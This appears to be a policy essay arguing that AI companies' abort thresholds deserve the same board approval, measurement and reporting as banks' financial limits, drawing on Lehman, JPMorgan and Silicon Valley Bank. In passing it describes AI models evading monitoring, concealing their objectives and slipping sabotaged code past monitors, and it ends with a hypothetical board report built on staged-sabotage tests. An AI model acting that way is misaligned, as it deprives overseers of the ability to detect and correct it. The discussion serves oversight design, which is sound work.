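The margin also has to cover improvement between tests. If a model could gain 4 points before its next test, the stop would have to fall to about 63, where it would halt 29% of models at 65. Anthropic's first policy included a margin for this purpose, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. That is a good reason to doubt the number six but a poor reason to have no number, since less reliable tests require a wider margin.

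Adding a margin does not help when a test has become too easy, because nearly every new model scores close to 100 and a high score no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. The funder Open Philanthropy has warned that existing tests of dangerous capabilities are inadequate and that the field needs much harder ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for safety frameworks because companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound, and fewer and fewer tests can establish one.

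### Anthropic's threshold and its six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met one of its own thresholds and, separately, that it had delayed training a model. Neither the threshold nor the delay fits the definition of an abort threshold.

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, a company can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

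Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The company revised the threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had been hard to put into practice.

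On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share offering document that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the finding on what it had observed from current models, although the independent evaluator METR had estimated five days earlier that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. A trigger based on expectations leaves time to prepare, but an outsider cannot check an expectation the way an auditor checks a cash balance. A less candid company could have avoided the trigger by claiming to expect less progress.

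The capability threshold has an indicator and a level, but meeting it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. A model that crosses it counts as highly capable, so Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and leaves out important information. Anthropic would have to delay only if it were well ahead of its competitors or if all of them had strong safeguards.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment (a closer match between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions)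 and better protection against theft. No incident had prompted the decision.

A good abort threshold should trigger before anything goes wrong, so the absence of an incident does not count against the delay. The delay was discretionary because no published rule required it. Amodei gave a minimum length and a month for restarting, but no score or security test that the company had to pass first. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. That is closer to a restart condition, although Anthropic decides what counts as an improvement.

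Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise is hard to assess because it covers every kind of danger but depends entirely on the beliefs of the people who would have to stop.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modeled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed model can start from better methods.

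Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The same forecasters expect that keeping to this as AI research accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The shorter wait has the larger effect because it would apply to one model after another. So what a company stops can matter more than how long it stops, and a board that approved a six-week pause might greatly overestimate the resulting delay.

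These estimates come from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, and they are very uncertain. They also measure only time, while the stated purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a delay can hurt Anthropic's position in the race and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

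### Is perplexity a good indicator?

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared indicator that would not depend on any particular test. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability pᵢ to each token that actually came next in a passage of N tokens, then:

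log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the measure pretraining loss because they take it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

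Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The measurements serve as the indicator, and the milestone is the condition for going further. The proposal also has a tentative level for a limit, because he expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

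Perplexity has practical advantages. It keeps falling as models improve, while most benchmarks become too easy within months or years. A company can also forecast it before a training run, so it could stop before the dangerous model exists. Tracking perplexity can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to pass through Pachocki's range. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks, which could fit between two quarterly board meetings.

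Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he praises OpenAI for publishing its data and adds Anthropic's, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes them.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

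In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to those models, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into improving capability in other ways.

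Kaplan also objects to that incentive. Companies that could not improve pretraining would turn to reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practice, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective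 or the way it splits text into tokens, since the company could have ordinary technical reasons for either change.

Splitting text into tokens differently can distort the comparison even when every company is honest. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 210 for each. If one company divides the passage into 300 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other uses 350 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.60, which appears far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Companies could fix this by using the same passages and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could set up a shared test fairly easily.

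Kaplan's alternative is to track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) offers a way to measure the first. Its statistical method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so analysts can compare models that never took the same tests. The method would capture the gains from reinforcement learning, but it still needs a supply of benchmarks that are hard enough. The ability to evade monitoring is a much more direct measure of danger, but a capable model might hide it. Anthropic's repeated revisions to its research threshold suggest that the effect on AI research is no easier to measure.

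Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements" from the start. Kaplan's objections are decisive against using perplexity alone, but weaker against using it as one of several indicators, any of which could trigger a stop, because a company would then have to keep every indicator from reaching its threshold. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much of the model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

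Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as it stands, but they note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit. They want a third party to make that decision, with auditors skilled enough to read the training code and data.

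## Risk limits in banks and why they failed

Banks have formal rules for who decides whether the firm has crossed a risk limit and who must be told. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) sets out the usual method. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, wrote it after finding in 2011 that few firms had effective systems of this kind. Banks with many limits have still failed, including Lehman Brothers in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

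### From risk appetite to limits

A bank first works out its risk capacity, the most risk it can take without breaking its regulators' capital or liquidity rules or failing to meet its obligations to depositors and others. Its board then approves a lower level of risk, called its risk appetite. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and regulators require it to keep $8 billion, so it can lose $4 billion without breaking the rules. If its board accepts estimated losses of up to $2.5 billion in a severe year, that leaves $1.5 billion in case the estimates are too low.

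The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the risk appetite and, once the board has approved it, divide it among the businesses. In this invented bank, the result might look like this:

| Business | Limit on estimated loss | Early warning | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $1.1 billion | $880 million | Head of corporate banking |
| Mortgages | $700 million | $560 million | Head of retail banking |
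| Trading | $400 million | $320 million | Head of trading |
| Held in reserve | $300 million | None | Chief risk officer |

These limits add up to exactly $2.5 billion. A bank can let them add up to more, on the theory that loans, mortgages and trading will not all go wrong in the same year. They may in a bad recession, so the principles say banks should consider how losses in one business compound losses in another. They also say limits should not be overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective, and that a bank should not simply copy its peers or adopt the regulator's minimum.

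The early warning gives the owner time to act. If the estimated trading loss rises to $340 million, the head of trading has to explain why and say what will bring it down. An estimate of $410 million breaches the limit, and the head of trading must promptly tell the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer monitors the same figure independently, so detecting a breach does not depend on the head of trading's honesty. If the breach could push the whole bank past its risk appetite, the chief risk officer must take it to the chief executive and the board. The chief executive also needs a policy on when to tell the bank's supervisor, and internal audit checks whether everyone follows these steps.

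In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer with experience of large, complex firms. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines for the largest of them. These banks were to sort breaches of their risk limits by severity, write down how they would resolve each one, and attach consequences to breaches that were large or kept recurring.

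Neither the principles nor the 2014 guidelines require a bank that breaches a limit to reduce its position. It can raise the limit instead, and sometimes it should. The Financial Stability Board gives three ways to raise one business's limit without exceeding the risk appetite of the whole bank: add to the bank's capacity (for instance by raising capital), cut risk in another business, or transfer some of another business's unused limit. The head of trading in the example could ask for $50 million of the mortgage business's unused limit. Without one of these steps, a higher limit lets the bank take more risk than its board agreed to.

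A recovery plan sets out what a bank will do if its limits fail and its survival is in doubt. It names triggers, such as a fall in capital or a loss of deposits, at which senior management or the board must get involved. It also lists options, such as selling a business, issuing shares or borrowing against bonds. These options have to work quickly, so a bank that plans to borrow against its bonds must sign the agreements and move the bonds to the right place beforehand.

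### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test starts with a bad event and calculates the damage. For a bank that owns bonds, the event might be a rise in interest rates, which makes existing bonds less valuable because new ones pay more. Duration, measured in years, describes how sensitive a bond's price is to this:

loss ≈ value of bonds × duration × rise in interest rates

A bank with $100 billion of bonds and a duration of five years would lose about $5 billion if rates rose by one percentage point. If it had $10 billion of capital, it would pass a test based on that scenario.

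In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused it. This bank would fail if interest rates rose by $10 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 5), or two percentage points. Directors may find this much more useful than knowing that the bank survives a one-point rise, because they can ask whether a two-point rise is really unlikely. The yield on five-year US government bonds rose by more than that in 2022 alone. The same method works for deposits. Management can calculate what share of customers would have to leave in a day to exhaust the cash the bank could raise that day, then ask what might make them leave.

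A reverse stress test stops banks from choosing a scenario mild enough to pass, which is a common evasion. It does not measure how probable the failure is, and directors can still dismiss an uncomfortable answer as far-fetched. The Financial Stability Board asks for something close to a reverse stress test when it says that banks should use stress tests to learn what events might push them outside their risk appetite or capacity.

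### Lehman Brothers

Lehman, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the largest such filing in financial history according to CNNMoney (2010). The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. According to his *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), Lehman had mostly sold the property deals and corporate loans it arranged, but it changed its strategy to keep more of them, and it continued to do so after the American mortgage market started to fail in 2007.

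Lehman had a single firm-wide limit, called the risk appetite limit. This was Lehman's estimate of how much it could lose without endangering employees' pay or shareholders' returns, according to the training company Financial Training Partners. Management raised the limit from $2.3 billion in 2006 to $3.3 billion for 2007, then to $3.5 billion that autumn to make room for Lehman's share in the purchase of Archstone, an apartment company, and then to $4 billion for 2008. Lehman still exceeded the limit for roughly the last two quarters of 2007, and by several hundred million dollars in the autumn. The Economist (2010), citing the examiner's findings, reported that Lehman's directors did not know about the breach for several months of that year.

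Lehman also had a limit on the size of any single deal, meant to stop one bad loan from doing too much harm. Management decided not to enforce it on loans for corporate takeovers, and committed about $10 billion more than the limit allowed. An executive later wrote to a colleague that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits", in an email quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lehman’s collapse was all its own fault*.

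Lehman's stress tests left out its real estate and private equity investments, which were among its riskiest and hardest to sell. When the bank included them in a 2008 test, the estimated loss was $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from those investments. A director relying on the earlier tests would have seen only about a fifth of the estimated loss.

The board was also late to learn that Lehman was running out of cash. The bank reported a pool of assets that it could supposedly sell at short notice, but according to an internal document of 9 September 2008, almost 40% of it would be hard to turn into money. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity* reports that the directors learned only at a meeting on the evening of 14 September that much of the pool was tied up as collateral, including $17 billion at JPMorgan. They voted for bankruptcy at the same meeting.

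Valukas found no claim worth pursuing against Lehman's officers for ignoring the limits, or against its directors for failing to monitor the risks. The limits were Lehman's own policy, and management had discretion to exceed them.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The trades belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which invested the deposits the bank had not lent out. The office's London positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man placing them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses in March 2013.

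The bank had a limit of $125 million on its total value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss it should rarely exceed. In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the bank over this limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new model, which cut the office's own value-at-risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, while the traders continued to add to their positions.

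Other measures gave clearer warnings. One limit capped how much the office would lose if the cost of insuring corporate debt rose slightly. By mid-April the office had exceeded it by more than 1,000%, and the bank responded by no longer relying on that measure. A calculation made for regulators put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to what the bank eventually lost, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

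Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes the Senate report's finding that JPMorgan treated its risk measures as "guidelines and red flags". Dimon said that a breach was supposed to start a conversation, not automatically freeze or unwind the trades. This is a reasonable policy for a bank with thousands of limits, because traders will cross many of them for harmless reasons. But the investigators found few emails, messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the strategy made sense.

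Managers, risk staff and the traders received reports of the breaches, but the board knew much less. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers had learned of serious problems with how the traders valued their positions, but had not promptly told the board's audit committee. JPMorgan admitted the facts and paid about $920 million to four regulators, which it could afford after making a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012.

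### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of this money into long-term bonds. Then interest rates rose, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits.

The bank had a limit that should have caught this. It restricted how far the bank's economic value of equity could fall if interest rates moved. Economic value of equity is the present value of a bank's assets minus the present value of its debts, including deposits. The limit had an inner and an outer level, much like the early warning and limit in the example above. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the bank had breached the limit on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reproduces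 an internal chart in which the figure was past the limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022.

In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This mattered because a deposit that stays for years at a low interest rate becomes more valuable to a bank as rates rise. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of five years and $90 billion of deposits with an assumed duration of two. If rates rise by one point, the assets lose $5 billion and the value of the deposits owed falls by $1.8 billion, so equity drops by $3.2 billion, or 32%. If the bank instead assumes a duration of four years for its deposits, equity drops by only $1.4 billion, or 14%. With a limit of 20%, the new assumption would bring the bank back within its limit without it selling any bonds.

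Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the Federal Reserve calls the assumption poorly supported because most of the deposits had arrived so recently. Between March and July 2022 the bank also removed its hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates. Management wanted to take the profit on them and was more worried about what falling rates would do to the bank's income. By the autumn the bank was in breach again.

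The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the other directors knew the bank had been over its limits for years. The bank's policy on interest rate risk had no rule for reporting prolonged breaches. The board's risk appetite statement did not cover a rise in rates, because it included only a short-term measure of income, tested against a gradual one-point fall in rates over 12 months.

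Something similar happened with cash. From July 2022, Regulation YY required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover the withdrawals predicted in its own 30-day stress test. At the end of August, the bank was about $18 billion short. In October, management changed two assumptions in the test, which cut the requirement by roughly $13 billion. The reviewers could not establish why, but they noted that both changes made the test less cautious while the bank was failing it badly. Management also began to borrow more and look for new sources of cash, but had not finished this work by March 2023. The board's papers did not properly describe the loss of deposits until November 2022.

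Even the stricter version of the test would have been far too mild. It assumed that many of the withdrawals in a crisis would come in the second and third months. When supervisors asked what would happen if they came in the first month, the worst case was an extra $27 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected them to take $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. In 2022 the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and when the run came it could not move its bonds there fast enough.

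The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and less than seven weeks to do their work. They were also judging a bank that their own institution had supervised, but they criticized the supervisors harshly too, which makes their account of the bank easier to trust. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also concluded that management had emphasized growth and failed to put adequate controls in place.

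### Did the banks change the limit instead of the position?

Lehman raised its limit, JPMorgan raised a limit and replaced a model, and Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions twice. Courthouse News reports that Valukas told Congress that Lehman raised its limits when it exceeded them. In each case, the bank made the change during a breach, and the change reduced or removed the breach while the underlying position stayed the same or grew. None of the banks made room for more risk in a legitimate way, such as by raising capital first.

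Still, three failures are weak evidence about how often this happens or how much harm it does. Inquiries follow disasters, so they would not cover a bank that raised its limits during a breach and prospered. JPMorgan survived easily. A new model can also be better than the old one, which may have shown a breach because it was wrong. Lehman's case differs from the other two because its executives had openly decided to take more risk and saw the higher limit as part of that strategy.

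A simple way to tell whether a bank changed its risk model for good reasons or for convenience is to run the old and new models together for a while and report both results. JPMorgan did this only after the losses, when it went back to the old model in May 2012 and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. A director who had seen a gap like that in February could have questioned it without understanding credit derivatives.

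Managers also prefer to change the limit because reducing a position usually means reporting a loss, while changing an assumption costs nothing that quarter. Executives at Silicon Valley Bank had a personal reason as well, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and share performance, with no adjustment for risk. When the bank finally sold $21 billion of bonds, it announced an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and the run started the next day. Selling in 2021 would probably have meant a much smaller loss. If a bank lets a breach continue for years, obeying the limit may itself become dangerous.

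### Limits that bind from outside

Management cannot raise a limit that Congress has set. In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the cost to taxpayers much larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires a bank's regulator to take certain steps when the bank's capital falls.

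A bank's category depends on its worst result across several capital ratios. This table uses the ratio of common equity, roughly the shareholders' money, to assets weighted by risk, except in the last category, which uses a simpler ratio of tangible equity to total assets.

| Category | Ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% to 6.5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
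| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and restrict its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for instance by ordering a share sale or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The regulator generally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship |

This has most of what the banks' own limits lacked. The levels are public, the responses become harsher in a fixed order, and someone other than management has to carry them out.

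The system's main weakness is that it is triggered late. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through it. The auditors explained that capital lags behind other signs of trouble. A bank's loans can deteriorate, and its cash can run short, long before losses reduce its reported capital. The auditors recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers, and in 2023 noted that regulators had still not done so.

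Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios lagged far behind its losses. Banks can record bonds at cost if they intend to hold them to maturity, so much of the fall in the value of the bank's bonds did not lower its capital ratios. In August 2022 supervisors gave its capital the highest rating available. The bank failed seven months later without having triggered prompt corrective action.

The 30-day liquidity rule, by contrast, was imposed from outside and showed the problem in time, but no specific action had to follow when the bank fell short. Management and supervisors agreed to call the deficit an "operational" shortfall. The Federal Reserve later concluded that it violated the regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action. Supervisors had also seen the breaches of the interest rate limit in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but raised them only informally. When the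 bank closed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

Outside enforcement therefore helps most when the trigger comes early and the response is compulsory, and neither bank rule had both features. Lawmakers are understandably reluctant to require drastic action early, because an early trigger catches more banks that would have recovered. If Congress had made the interest rate limit compulsory, supervisors would have had to step in at Silicon Valley Bank in 2017, when it was profitable and nearly six years from failure. Shareholders would have called the intervention a false alarm, and it would have looked like one for several years.

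### Which lessons need loss data

Banks set many of their limits from records of past losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the standard formula for loans:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

If 2% of borrowers default in a year and the bank loses 40% of what they owe, it should expect to lose $8,000 a year for every $1 million it has lent. A bank with records of thousands of old loans can check each of these numbers. Without such records, it could be wrong by a factor of ten and not find out for years.

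Banks need this kind of data to decide how high to set a limit. They also need it to place the early warning, because the gap between the warning and the limit has to be wide enough for a typical bad month, and to divide the risk appetite among businesses, because someone has to know that $100 million of risk in mortgages is comparable to $100 million in trading. They need it most of all to justify letting limits add up to more than the total, which requires evidence about how often different businesses lose money together. When a new model gives a lower number than the old one, only a record of outcomes can show which was right.

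The failures at the three banks had more to do with authority and reporting, and a board can set rules for both without loss data. It can bar the people who profit from a position from raising its limit or approving the model that measures it. It can require management to end a breach by a set date or come back and ask for more time. It can also require that every long breach be reported to the full board and that stress tests leave nothing out. If Lehman's directors had been given a list of what the stress tests covered, they could have seen that the bank's riskiest property deals were missing, even without a probability of default.

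Recovery plans mostly belong in this group too. Silicon Valley Bank could have tried moving its bonds on a quiet day and discovered that it couldn't do so quickly.

Reverse stress tests need some data, but not a history of failures. The bank in the earlier example could learn from its balance sheet alone that a two-point rise in interest rates would ruin it. Past rates would help its directors judge how likely such a rise was, but even without that history they could decide that a bank should be able to survive one.

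## Putting abort thresholds beside financial limits

Rules about authority and reporting do not depend on loss data, so a board can set them for dangerous AI as well as for money. The argument for giving abort thresholds the same standing as financial limits has three premises:

1. Boards enforce what they approve, measure and review on a schedule.
2. Financial limits already get this treatment.
3. Catastrophic risk matters at least as much as financial loss.

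If all three are true, boards should approve, measure and review abort thresholds in the same way.

### Objections and replies

Boards do not enforce everything they approve and review, as the long breaches at Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank show. It is more plausible that boards rarely enforce a limit they never see. Most directors at both banks apparently went months without hearing of the breaches. Two cases are too few to prove this, and a regular report would not have stopped managers from changing the assumptions behind it. So a schedule is probably necessary, but it has to come with a rule on who may change the limit.

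Financial limits get regular attention, but much of their force comes from auditors and lenders. Listing an abort threshold under the cash balance does not give it the same outside enforcement. A board can partly make up for this by hiring outside testers who report directly to the directors, though the board can also end the testers' contract, and a borrower has no such power over its lenders.

Anthropic's leaders would find it hard to argue that catastrophic risk is too small for abort thresholds to deserve equal standing with financial limits. The company's share offering document warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers all AI, not one company's models. But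 even if the lower figure were a thousand times too high, the chance would be one in 10,000, which for 8 billion people is an average of 800,000 deaths.

A director may object that a rival will release the same thing anyway, which is harder to answer. If that is true, the company may lose its customers and save few lives by stopping. But this is a reason to write a different threshold, which the board could still approve and review on a schedule. For example, the board could say in advance that a stop does not apply if outside testers confirm that an equally dangerous model is already on sale. If the board leaves the exception vague until a breach occurs, management can easily use a careless rival to justify continuing.

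Another worry is false precision. A page that lists $30 billion of cash above a virus test score of 58 makes the two figures look equally reliable, although the score could easily be 5 points off. Printing the score's range and the tester's name helps, but less so if the tests are getting worse. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A board should probably treat a test it no longer trusts as a breach of the threshold, as it would a month in which nobody could determine the cash balance.

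Thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research so often that a yearly review would be far too slow. But the test and the score go out of date much faster than the rules about who decides, how quickly, and what has to happen before a restart. A board could keep those rules for years and give each test an expiry date, say 90 days after approval. If a test expired, the company could keep using models it had already cleared but could not train or release a new one until the board approved a replacement test. Without that default, an obsolete threshold would lapse, and the managers it restrains would benefit from any delay in replacing it.

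Frequent renewal gives management four chances a year to ask for an easier test. To guard against this, the board could require outside testers to compare the old and new tests side by side, as a bank can with its old and new risk models.

### Equal procedure without a common currency

Abort thresholds and financial limits can share a report and a procedure without being converted into a common unit. Under that procedure, the board approves every limit, someone independent measures it, the results arrive on the same dates, and each breach is assigned to someone with a deadline. People's strongest objection to a combined report is that it invites directors to trade lives against revenue. It would do so if every row were converted into one unit, usually dollars, because a good result in one row could then offset a bad result in another.

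Suppose withdrawing a model would cost $2 billion a month, and analysts put the chance that it enables an attack killing 10,000 people at one in 1,000 a month. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is 10 deaths, or $100 million, a month, so the company would keep selling the model. If the real chance is one in 20, the expected harm is $5 billion a month and the company should withdraw it. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a new model, so weighing deaths against revenue in dollars would make the decision depend on a guess.

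Every stop level trades danger against the cost of false alarms, as economists would point out. A board that sets its stop at 67 instead of 63 accepts more danger in return for fewer false alarms. It should consider what false alarms cost when it chooses the level, but it can do that once, before any model has crossed it. After a breach, revenue should no longer count. Financial limits often work this way. A company with $10 billion more cash than it needs is still in default if it breaks a covenant (a condition in a loan agreement) on its total debt.

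A board can use the same procedure for abort thresholds and financial limits without making them equally flexible. A bank with thousands of limits can respond to a breach by discussing it, but an AI company might have only five abort thresholds. A threshold that the company can pass after only a discussion is at best a capability threshold rather than an abort threshold.

### A one-page board report

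A hypothetical company has $30 billion in cash, and its lenders require it to keep at least $15 billion. It earns $5 billion a month and has committed to spend $6 billion.

| Limit | Indicator | Latest | Warning level | Stop level | Owner | Deadline | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Months until cash falls to $15 billion | 15 | 9 | 6 | Chief financial officer | Rescue plan within 10 days | Majority of the board |
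| Debt covenant | Cash at month end | $30 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion | Treasurer | Tell lenders within 24 hours | Lenders and board together |
| Abort threshold: biological misuse | Score out of 100 on a virus-making test | 58 (53 to 63) | 60 | 67 | Head of safety | End all access within 24 hours | Five of seven directors, after outside testers' written advice, and never during a breach |
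| Abort threshold: loss of control | Share of staged sabotage that monitoring misses | 1% | 2% | 5% | Head of security | End internal use within 4 hours | Five of seven directors, after outside testers' written advice, and never during a breach |

For the last row, testers tell a copy of the model to slip harmful code past the company's monitoring, then count how often it succeeds. The deadline is shorter because customers do not depend on the company's internal use of the model, so stopping that use suddenly hurts fewer people.

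During a breach, five directors can vote to overrule a stop if they give written reasons, but they cannot change the stop level. After an override, the report would keep showing a breach for as long as the model ran.

Now suppose that outside testers find a better way to prompt the company's best-selling model, three months after its release.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The testers record a score of 68 and send it to the head of safety, the chief executive and the chair of the board at the same time. |
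| 3 | The head of safety confirms that they tested the right model and marked the answers correctly. |
| 5 | The chief financial officer estimates that withdrawing the model will cut revenue by 40%. |
| 8 | The directors meet by telephone. Two want to wait for a second test. Overruling the stop takes five votes, so it goes ahead. |
| 9 | The company announces the withdrawal to customers, lenders and investors together. |
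| 10 | Engineers start moving customers to an older model that scored 41, beginning with hospitals. |
| 22 | Engineers cut off all remaining access, including employees' access. |
| 24 | Internal audit checks the access logs and tells the board that nobody can use the model. |
| 25 | The chief financial officer updates the liquidity row from 15 months to 5, which is a second breach. |

A retest should not cancel a breach, though it was sensible of the two directors to want another test. Suppose a model exactly at the danger level has a 95% chance of scoring above the stop level on each test. If management could order ten retests and pick the lowest score, it would have about a 40% chance of getting a pass, assuming the errors are independent. The company can still run more tests during the stop and use the results to argue for a restart.

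The stop would have gone ahead even if the directors had been on a plane or had failed to agree. Under a policy that only requires a meeting, the model would have stayed on sale in either case.

### What a stop costs

Before the breach, the company was losing $1 billion a month and would have reached its lenders' minimum in 15 months. The stop cuts monthly revenue to $3 billion while spending stays at $6 billion, so the loss rises to $3 billion a month:

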